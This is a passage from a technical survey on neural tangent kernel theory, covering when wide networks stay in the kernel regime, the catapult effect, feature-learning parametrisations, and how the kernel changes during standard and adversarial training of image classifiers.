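Whether a deep network stays in the kernel regime also depends on the variance of its initial weights. For ReLU networks, gradients grow with depth when the variance is above the $2/m$ of He initialisation (the chaotic phase) and shrink when it is below (the ordered phase). Seleznova and Kutyniok prove that in the ordered phase the kernel becomes deterministic and its relative change in the first gradient step tends to zero, even when depth $L$ grows in proportion to width $m$. In the chaotic phase, the kernel's fluctuations grow exponentially with $L/m$, and its relative change tends to infinity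 for a fixed step size. They conclude that a deep network with a non-negligible depth-to-width ratio can stay in the kernel regime only if it starts in the ordered phase.

The drawback of this stability is that, with a variance of $1/m$, the squared gradient halves at every layer as it propagates backward, shrinking by a factor of about a million after 20 layers. The kernel also takes nearly the same value on every pair of inputs, so gradient descent hardly learns to tell them apart. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) takes the width to infinity first and similarly finds that the kernel regime then becomes trivial as depth grows.

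Even in the ordered phase, the theorem on kernel movement covers only the first training step. When Seleznova and Kutyniok trained 20-layer networks of width 300 on MNIST with Adam, a variant of gradient descent, the kernel changed in all phases. It tended towards larger values for pairs of images in the same class, and so reflected information about the classes that a kernel fixed before training cannot contain.

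### Large learning rates

Gradient descent on a linear model diverges when the step size $h$ exceeds 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix. A wide network can survive such steps, but only by changing its kernel. The small linear-activation network shows how. With label 0 and finite steps, it follows

$$f_{k+1}=f_k\Big(1-hK_k+\frac{h^2f_k^2}{m}\Big),\qquad K_{k+1}=K_k+\frac{hf_k^2}{m}\,\big(hK_k-4\big).$$

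The linearised network keeps $K$ fixed and omits the terms in $f^2/m$, which are negligible while the output is small. Let $m=1{,}000$, $K=2$ and $f=1$ at the start. With a step size of $h=0.5$, the output is almost zero after one step and the kernel has changed by less than 0.1 per cent. With $h=1.5$, the output changes sign and roughly doubles in size at each of the first few steps, reaching a size of about 19 after five. By then $f^2/m$ is no longer small, and the kernel falls to about 0.12. A step size of 1.5 is now well within the stable range, so the network converges.

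*The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020) calls this the catapult effect and distinguishes three phases: lazy training at small learning rates, the catapult at intermediate ones and divergence at large ones. In this model the catapult phase ends at $h=4/K$. For ReLU networks the paper conjectures a maximum learning rate of about 12 divided by the largest initial eigenvalue, and confirms it in many cases. Greater width does not prevent the effect. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) explains that the output has to grow to order $\sqrt m$ before the kernel changes noticeably, but because the growth is exponential, this takes only about $\ln m$ steps.

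Starting below the threshold does not guarantee a fixed kernel either. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the training loss, tends to rise during training until it reaches $2/h$, or 200 for a step size $h$ of 0.01, and then hovers there. Lowering the step size makes the sharpness rise again until it reaches the new limit. Under squared loss with small errors, the sharpness is close to the largest eigenvalue of the empirical Gram matrix, so the kernel must be growing too.

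### Infinitely wide networks that learn features

Chizat and colleagues traced the fixed kernel to the factor $1/\sqrt m$ in front of the output. If the small network uses $1/m$ instead, and the learning rate is multiplied by $m$ so that the output still learns at a normal speed, the kernel, with the learning rate included, changes at the rate $-4f(f-y)$, which does not depend on the width. With label 1 and a starting output of $f=0$, the kernel grows from $K=2$ to $\sqrt8\approx2.83$, a rise of 41 per cent, even at infinite width.

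In the mean-field scaling, an infinitely wide two-layer network is described by a probability distribution over the weights of a single neuron, and training changes this distribution according to a nonlinear differential equation. The kernel is an average over the distribution, so it is deterministic but changes during training.

Deep networks need more care, because a factor of $1/m$ at every layer shrinks the signal to nothing. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) describes a setting in which such networks are trivial only at initialisation and every layer learns features after the first gradient step. The better-known solution is Yang and Hu's maximal update parametrisation, from *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020), which scales each layer so that every weight matrix moves as much as possible without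 making the activations or outputs blow up. Dividing the output of a standard network by $\sqrt m$ and keeping the learning rate constant is enough to produce some feature learning, and a further change to the first layer extends it to all layers.

*Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) compares scalings in three-layer networks of increasing width. The features stay rich under both the tangent-kernel and maximal-update scalings, but they barely change from their random initialization under the first and adapt to the data under the second.

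### Kernel and network accuracy on images

How much it helps in practice for the kernel to change during training depends on the architecture. In 2019, Arora and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to compare 1,024-channel convolutional networks with regression on their exact infinite-width kernels. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues ran a larger comparison on the same dataset in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020). Both studies used squared loss, and the baselines below had no data augmentation or weight decay. Pooling means averaging each feature over all positions in the image before the last layer. The figures are test accuracies in per cent.

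| Study | Architecture | Finite network | NTK regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Convolutional, 3 layers | 60.0 | 64.5 |
| | Convolutional, 11 layers | 69.5 | 65.9 |
| | Convolutional, 21 layers | 75.6 | 64.1 |
| | With pooling, 3 layers | 63.8 | 70.5 |
| | With pooling, 11 layers | 82.9 | 77.4 |
| | With pooling, 21 layers | 83.3 | 77.1 |
| Lee and colleagues | Fully connected, 3 layers | 46.2 | 58.3 |
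| | Convolutional, 8 layers | 60.7 | 66.8 |
| | With pooling, 8 layers | 80.6 | 77.0 |

The kernel performs better than fully connected and shallow finite networks but worse than deep convolutional ones. Without pooling, the kernel gains almost nothing from depth, while the finite network gains more than 15 points between 3 and 21 layers.

For fully connected architectures, the kernel outperforms the network mostly because it has no random initial function. When Lee and colleagues averaged the outputs of 64 networks, the gap closed. Weight decay combined with early stopping raised the accuracy of the convolutional network without pooling by 10 to 15 points, enough to overtake its kernel. Suitable image preprocessing brought the pooled kernel within one or two points of the network.

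Lee and colleagues also found that the kernel of an untrained network, which corresponds to training only the last layer, usually did slightly better than the NTK. Training the hidden layers therefore helps little when their features cannot change.

Vyas and colleagues measured how fast test error falls as the training set grows, because a ranking at one dataset size may reverse with more data. On a task of telling dogs from horses in small synthetic photographs, the error fell roughly as $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, with $\beta=0.307$ for a convolutional network, 0.213 for its infinite-width NTK and 0.185 for its empirical NTK at initialisation. At these rates, halving the error takes about 10 times as much data for the network, 26 times for the infinite-width kernel and 42 times for the empirical one.

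They designed the experiment to favour agreement. The networks used the tangent-kernel scaling, and the learning rate stayed below the threshold at which linearised training diverges, so neither mean-field scaling nor the catapult effect can explain the difference. A learning rate ten times lower still gave the network an exponent of 0.262. The remaining explanation is finite width. With the training set held at 4,000 images, widening the network first improved its accuracy and then reduced it towards the kernel's. The decline was clearer on a second task, with 1,000 street-number images and widths up to 4,096. Past a certain width, a network with this scaling gets worse because it loses the ability to adapt its features.

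In *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) directly tested one of the theory's conditions. Natural gradient descent, which uses curvature to rescale each step, should converge very fast near the kernel regime. The proof requires an invertible Gram matrix and a stable Jacobian, the matrix of parameter gradients at the training inputs. Stable here means that within a given distance of the initial parameters, the Jacobian changes by at most a sixth of the square root of the Gram matrix's smallest eigenvalue.

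Networks of moderate width satisfied the condition on the Gram matrix, but no network tested satisfied the condition on the Jacobian. A two-layer ReLU network trained on 16 points in the plane failed it even at a width of ten million. The theoretical bound on the Jacobian's change shrinks only as $m^{-1/6}$, so halving the bound takes 64 times the width. A wide residual network trained on 400 CIFAR-10 images missed the requirement by many orders of magnitude, and adding data widened the gap. Wenger and colleagues report that kernel theory was no better a guide for estimating uncertainty or for learning tasks one after another.

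A network can fail the Jacobian test and still make predictions close to the kernel's. The condition is sufficient for fast convergence but may not be necessary, and Wenger and colleagues checked it at random points near initialization rather than along the training path. The test shows that convergence theorems of this kind do not apply to networks of practical size, and later work has not changed that. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (2026) gives a formally verified theorem for two-layer networks with smooth activations. It reduces the width needed for one step of the proof by a factor of 36 to 121, but the whole theorem still requires $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ neurons on small examples.

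### A function that fixed kernels learn slowly

For some targets, learned features have a proven advantage. Huang and Yau point to several constructions, including one by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li for residual networks. In a particularly simple case, each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random signs, and the label is the product $x_ix_j$ for a pair of coordinates $(i,j)$ that the learner has to discover.

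There are $N=d(d-1)/2$ possible pairs, and the products for different pairs are uncorrelated. As functions, they form a set of $N$ perpendicular vectors of length 1. Whatever the labels, a kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of the $n$ functions $K(\cdot,x_1),\dots,K(\cdot,x_n)$. These span a space of at most $n$ dimensions, and the squared lengths of the projections of the $N$ vectors onto that space add up to at most $n$. Averaged over the possible pairs, the squared error is therefore at least

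$$1-\frac nN .$$

Always predicting zero gives an error of 1. With $d=1{,}000$ there are 499,500 pairs, so any fixed kernel needs about 250,000 examples to halve that error. The bound holds for every ridge penalty and stopping time, and for support vector machines.

A network can represent the target with four ReLU neurons, since $x_ix_j=\tfrac12\big(|x_i+x_j|-|x_i-x_j|\big)$ and each absolute value takes two. Gradient descent can find these neurons. Early in training, the average gradient pushes a neuron's weight on $x_i$ in proportion to its weight on $x_j$, and vice versa. The two weights reinforce each other and grow exponentially, while those on irrelevant coordinates receive a much weaker push. In 2023 Margalit Glasgow proved that ordinary minibatch gradient descent, training both layers of a two-layer ReLU network, learns this function from about $d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors.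 A fixed kernel needs on the order of $d^2$ examples because its features do not change to favour the relevant pair.

### Kernels taken after training

The same argument suggests that the kernel description might work if the kernel is computed after the network has learned its features. Vyas and colleagues trained a network on $n$ images, extracted its empirical NTK and fitted that kernel to the same images from scratch. The fitted kernel was about as accurate as the network, as Philip Long and others had found before. When they fitted the extracted kernel to just 500 images, its accuracy still rose steadily as the network's own training set grew from 500 to about a million.

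However, no single extracted kernel matched the network's rate of improvement with more data. Kernels frozen after training on 16,000 or 64,000 images improved only slowly with further data, with exponents of about 0.10. The network's exponent was higher, at 0.307, because its features continued to improve.

Two studies describe the pace of that improvement differently, but their findings are compatible, as Vyas and colleagues note. Stanislav Fort and colleagues reported in 2020 that the kernel changes quickly in the first few epochs and slowly afterwards. Vyas and colleagues plotted error against time on logarithmic scales and found no such transition. The kernel stayed almost constant for about half an epoch, then improved at a steady rate until the network had nearly fitted its data. A steady rate on these scales means that going from epoch 16 to epoch 32 brings the same proportional gain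 as going from epoch 1 to epoch 2. The kernel therefore changes little over any short stretch late in training, and a linear model can be accurate there.

Fine-tuning, which continues the training of a pretrained model on a new task, often resembles such a stretch. The features are already good, and if the model's outputs are nearly right, the weights need to change little. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) summarises earlier work showing that large language models can behave like kernel methods when the fine-tuning task is written as a text prompt, under conditions on the prompt and the scale of training. It also tests empirically for lazy behaviour in LLaMA-3-8B. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats regularised fine-tuning as regression with the NTK at the pretrained weights, and uses the kernel's eigenvalues to help choose which parameters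 to train.

Recent work extends NTK theory to transformers. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the NTK of sufficiently wide networks containing transformer decoders stays stable during fine-tuning. For shallow transformers trained from a random start, *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers* (2026) shows that the empirical NTK converges to a fixed kernel as the number of independent attention heads grows, so the number of heads plays the role of width. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) uses a weaker condition. It defines the NTK for the distribution of the parameters at a given moment, and its convergence guarantee requires that kernel to be well conditioned.

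Unlike the kernel in most of the robustness theorems, the fine-tuning kernel depends on the pretraining data and has no closed formula. Results that use the explicit ReLU kernel, such as the optimal stopping time of Hou and colleagues, therefore do not apply to it. Arguments that hold for any fixed kernel still apply to the linearised model. For example, sorting the labels' contributions still gives the smallest number of flipped fine-tuning labels that changes a regression prediction, provided the pretrained weights are clean. Whether the fine-tuned model itself resists that many flips depends on how much it differs from its linearisation under the worst of them.

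## How the kernel changes during standard and adversarial training

A network outside the kernel regime still has a tangent kernel at every moment of training. Researchers can compute it from the current weights at successive epochs to see how the network's features change. For adversarial training, these measurements can help show whether a robust network has different features from an ordinary one or uses the same features differently, which researchers cannot determine from fixed-kernel theory.

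### Measuring a moving kernel

Computing the empirical NTK on a whole dataset would cost too much, so researchers pick a few hundred training images and compute the Gram matrix on those. A ten-class network has ten outputs, each with its own Gram matrix, and the usual practice is to average the ten. The distance between two such matrices is

$$d(K_1,K_2)=1-\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K_1K_2)}{\|K_1\|_F\,\|K_2\|_F},$$

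where $\|K\|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the matrices, treated as long lists of numbers. It ignores any overall factor. That is sensible because doubling a kernel doubles the speed of training but cancels in the fully trained prediction $K(x,X)K^{-1}y$.

In the two-point example, suppose training changed the off-diagonal entries of the Gram matrix from $1/6$ to $-1/6$. The eigenvalues $2/3$ and $1/3$ would swap directions, so the network would fit opposite labels faster than equal ones. The distance between the old and new kernels would be 0.2, which corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees.

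Small distances are easy to misread because they grow with the square of the angle. A distance of 0.001 between successive epochs is a turn of 2.6 degrees, and twenty such turns in the same direction add up to 51 degrees, or a distance of 0.37. A low kernel velocity, meaning distance per unit of training time, therefore does not prove that the kernel has stopped moving.

Two further quantities describe the eigenvalues $s_i$. The share of the top $p$ eigenvalues is $\sum_{i\le p}s_i^2/\sum_i s_i^2$. The effective rank is $\exp(-\sum_i q_i\ln q_i)$ with $q_i=s_i/\sum_j s_j$, and it is largest when all eigenvalues are equal. In the two-point example, the top eigenvalue has an 80 per cent share and the effective rank is 1.89 out of a maximum of 2.

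### Standard training

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tracked the kernel of a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The kernel's direction changed quickly for the first few epochs, then kept changing at a slow, steady rate for the rest of training. The same happened at a constant learning rate, so cuts in the learning rate cannot explain the slowdown.

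Fort and colleagues tested when the kernel becomes useful by training the network normally up to some epoch, replacing it with its linearisation at the current weights, and then training the linear model. Linearising at the start gives the ordinary NTK method. Linearising after three or four epochs instead cut the error at least threefold, and linearising after 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs gave a model about as accurate as the fully trained network. These figures slightly overstate the linear model's accuracy, because each linear run was stopped at its lowest test error.

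Linearising too early fails partly because curvature matters early in training even when gradient steps are small, as the theory of finite-width drift would suggest. Fort and colleagues also continued training the real network with a learning rate a hundred times smaller. When they switched during the first few epochs, this slow training still beat the linear model, but after later switches the two performed about equally well.

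The same few epochs largely determine which region of low error the network reaches. Fort and colleagues copied a network at different points in training and trained the copies on differently shuffled data. Copies made very early reached separate regions, with higher error on the straight line between them, while copies made after two or three epochs reached the same region. The kernel changed more slowly as this error barrier disappeared.

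A linear model can be accurate without describing the network it came from. The linear model of a wide residual network learned to classify well, but putting its trained weights back into the network did not improve the network's accuracy.

For standard training, *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports that larger learning rates leave the final kernel's leading eigenvectors better aligned with the labels. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) reports that label alignment barely changed in experiments on standard image datasets, and that changes in the kernel's trace and effective rank seemed unrelated to alignment.

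### Adversarial training settles the kernel early

Tsilivis and Kempe made the same kind of measurement under adversarial training. They trained small convolutional networks for 200 epochs at a constant learning rate, with and without 20-step PGD attacks. The $\ell_\infty$ budgets were 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They tracked the kernel on a single batch of a few hundred images.

The kernel rotated quickly at first under both standard and adversarial training. Under adversarial training it moved further from its initial value but stopped rotating and growing after a few epochs. Under standard training its norm kept increasing until it was orders of magnitude larger than under adversarial training.

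Tsilivis and Kempe suggest that a robust model should rate pairs of inputs as less similar, which would keep the kernel's entries small. But multiplying the kernel by a constant does not change the fully trained prediction, so the smaller norm cannot explain robustness by itself. Changes in the kernel's direction and in the relative sizes of its eigenvalues are more promising explanations.

The top 20 eigenvalues had a larger share of the spectrum under adversarial training. Tsilivis and Kempe conclude that the kernel comes to rely more on robust features, because the leading eigenvectors of their fixed kernels had given the most robust features. They did not test the robustness of features from the adversarially trained kernel, so their conclusion is an extrapolation from the fixed kernels.

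On MNIST, training against FGSM lowered the share of the kernel's top eigenvalues below its level in standard training. Tsilivis and Kempe connect this with catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on one-step attacks such as FGSM suddenly loses its robustness. If they are right, the kernel's concentration in its top eigenvalues accompanies robustness, not just training on attacked images.

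### Classifiers built on a frozen kernel

Tracking a kernel shows that it changes along with robustness, but not that the change makes the network robust. Loo, Hasani and colleagues tested for a causal link more directly in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training* (2022) by training new classifiers on frozen kernels.

They first trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, for up to 100 epochs on clean or attacked images. They then froze the kernel at the current weights $w_t$ and trained

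$$f(x)=\big\langle\nabla_wf(x;w_t),\,w-w_t\big\rangle$$

for another 100 epochs. This model leaves out the first network's output, so it starts from zero, as under mirrored initialisation. The first stage can affect the classifier only through the features it has learned.

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs. The attacks use PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. For comparison, ordinary adversarial training of the whole network reached 81.6 per cent on clean images and 51.8 per cent under attack.

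| Frozen kernel | Second stage | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Clean images | 34.1 | 0.0 |
| Untrained network | Attacked images | 10.5 | 6.3 |
| After standard training | Clean images | 85.1 | 41.4 |
| After standard training | Attacked images | 84.9 | 76.2 |
| After adversarial training | Clean images | 79.7 | 55.5 |
| After adversarial training | Attacked images | 81.2 | 57.5 |

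A classifier that used the adversarially trained network's kernel and saw only clean images in the second stage was slightly more robust than that network. Freezing the kernel after only 10 epochs of adversarial training raised robust accuracy further, to 62.1 per cent. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the kernel classifier reached 49.2 per cent robust accuracy, compared with 35.8 per cent for ordinary adversarial training.

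These comparisons are stronger evidence than a correlation, because the second stage is the same and only the kernel differs. But the untrained kernel also classifies clean images poorly, so its complete lack of robustness is partly due to features that are bad for the task in general.

The standard kernel's robustness is harder to explain. The kernel gave 41.4 per cent robust accuracy without any adversarial training, although the network it came from had almost no robustness. Loo and colleagues point out that a network's output accumulates changes made under every kernel it has had during training. The network had nearly fitted its data by about epoch 30, so the more robust kernels that came later could contribute little to its output. The kernel's robust accuracy also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of almost 10 percentage points.

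Keeping the kernel fixed mattered for robustness. Starting from the same 10-epoch network, Loo and colleagues subtracted its output but let the kernel change during clean training. Robust accuracy fell to about 45 per cent, even though the kernel moved a distance of only 0.014 at the lower of two learning rates. That distance corresponds to a rotation of nearly 10 degrees, so a small kernel distance can accompany a large difference in robustness.

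The most robust classifier in the table, at 76.2 per cent, came from adversarial training on the standard kernel. Loo and colleagues have no clear explanation, but they speculate that it helps to learn the features first and deal with attacks afterwards, or that training only a linear model avoids some of the instability of adversarial training.

All of these robust accuracies were measured with PGD, an attack designed for ordinary networks. Loo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown it to be reliable against models with the first network's output removed. If PGD misses the worst perturbations, the figures are too high. Attacks computed on these models also transferred poorly to fully trained networks, which could mean that the models use different features or that the attacks are weak. The figure of 76.2 per cent is best treated as provisional until someone tests the models with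 stronger attacks.

The transfer experiments also show a limit of the kernel attack described earlier. Adversarial examples computed from the ResNet's initial kernel did not transfer at all to the fully trained network. Attacks computed from the initial kernel had worked on Tsilivis and Kempe's wide two-layer networks because training barely changed the kernel.

### The kernel moves again when the learning rate falls

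Loo and colleagues saw the kernel come close to its final state within about 30 epochs of their 100-epoch runs, under both standard and adversarial training. In *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) trained the same architecture for 200 epochs with a perturbation budget of 8/255, cutting the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. The kernel changed quickly for about 10 epochs and then hardly at all until epoch 100. After the first cut it changed sharply again and kept changing until training ended.

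The kernels from different training methods were similar during the quiet phase and diverged after the learning rate fell. This seems to contradict Loo and colleagues' finding that adversarial training soon leads to a different kernel. However, when they switched a network from clean to attacked images at epoch 50, the kernel changed much less than it had at the start of training. The standard and adversarial kernels can therefore differ from each other, but by much less than either differs from the initial kernel.

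Li and colleagues used the similarity to speed up adversarial training. If attacked images matter mainly in the last phase, a network can begin with clean images, which take 25 seconds per epoch instead of 90. They tried this with TE, a variant of adversarial training that avoids robust overfitting, and measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Full adversarial training took 18,000 seconds and reached 50.5 per cent robust accuracy. Using clean images for the first 100 epochs reduced the time to 11,500 seconds and the accuracy to 49.0 per cent. With 140 clean epochs, training took 8,900 seconds and reached 47.2 per cent, but with 150 the accuracy dropped to 43.6 per cent.

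These results are more reliable than those for frozen kernels because they come from ordinary networks under stronger attacks. They also suggest that much of a robust network's early feature learning does not require attacked images. Tsilivis and Kempe previously suggested that robust features appear early, but they used a constant learning rate, so they could not have seen the later phase.

The longer runs also cast doubt on effective rank as a sign of robustness. Loo and colleagues had found a higher effective rank under adversarial training, and Li and colleagues confirmed this for the first 100 epochs. After the learning rate fell, standard, FGSM and PGD training all led to similar effective ranks, and TE led to a lower one, although only PGD and TE produced robust networks.

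A higher effective rank under adversarial training is compatible with the greater concentration that Tsilivis and Kempe observed. Squaring emphasises the largest eigenvalues, while the effective rank also depends heavily on the many small ones. For example, a kernel with one eigenvalue of 20 and 480 eigenvalues of 0.2 has an effective rank of about 262, and its top 20 eigenvalues account for 96 per cent of the sum of squared eigenvalues. A kernel with 100 equal eigenvalues has an effective rank of only 100, and its top 20 account for only 20 per cent of that sum.

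Li and colleagues drew the initial weights from different distributions and found that the networks ended with different kernels but similar accuracy, so robustness does not require one particular kernel.

### Using a learned kernel in the theory

In the experiments on practical networks, robust networks ended training with kernels very different from their initial ones. Theories that fix the kernel before training, including recent work such as the analysis by Hou and colleagues, cannot represent this change. Li and Li prove that the change is beneficial in their feature-learning model, where adversarial training on synthetic data learns the robust features and produces a network that classifies every training example correctly under every allowed perturbation. The experiments on real images cover only small datasets and a few convolutional architectures, and they measure the kernel on only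 a few hundred images.

A fixed-kernel analysis might still work for the slow phase of training if it starts from the learned kernel. Loo and colleagues' frozen models are a realistic test of such theories because they are linear in their trainable weights and reach good clean accuracy. Fu and Wang's fixed-kernel theory predicts that adversarial training eventually returns to the predictor that ordinary training reaches. On the frozen standard kernel, robust accuracy was 76.2 per cent after 100 epochs of adversarial training and 41.4 per cent after 100 epochs of ordinary training. Longer training might have narrowed the gap, but there was no sign of the predicted return within the length of a normal training run.

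Linearising an adversarially trained network has worked less well when the linear model keeps the network's original output. Tsilivis and Kempe linearised their CIFAR-10 network after 25 or 50 epochs and continued adversarial training on the linear model. Training did not collapse, but it seemed to stagnate compared with training the full network. The earlier they linearised, the larger the gap between clean and robust accuracy.

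Even when a learned kernel describes the last phase of training well, only some of the earlier results apply. An attacker who knows the trained weights can still differentiate the kernel formula with respect to the input. But as with fine-tuning, certificates against flipped labels hold for the linear model only if the attacker could not corrupt the data that shaped the kernel.
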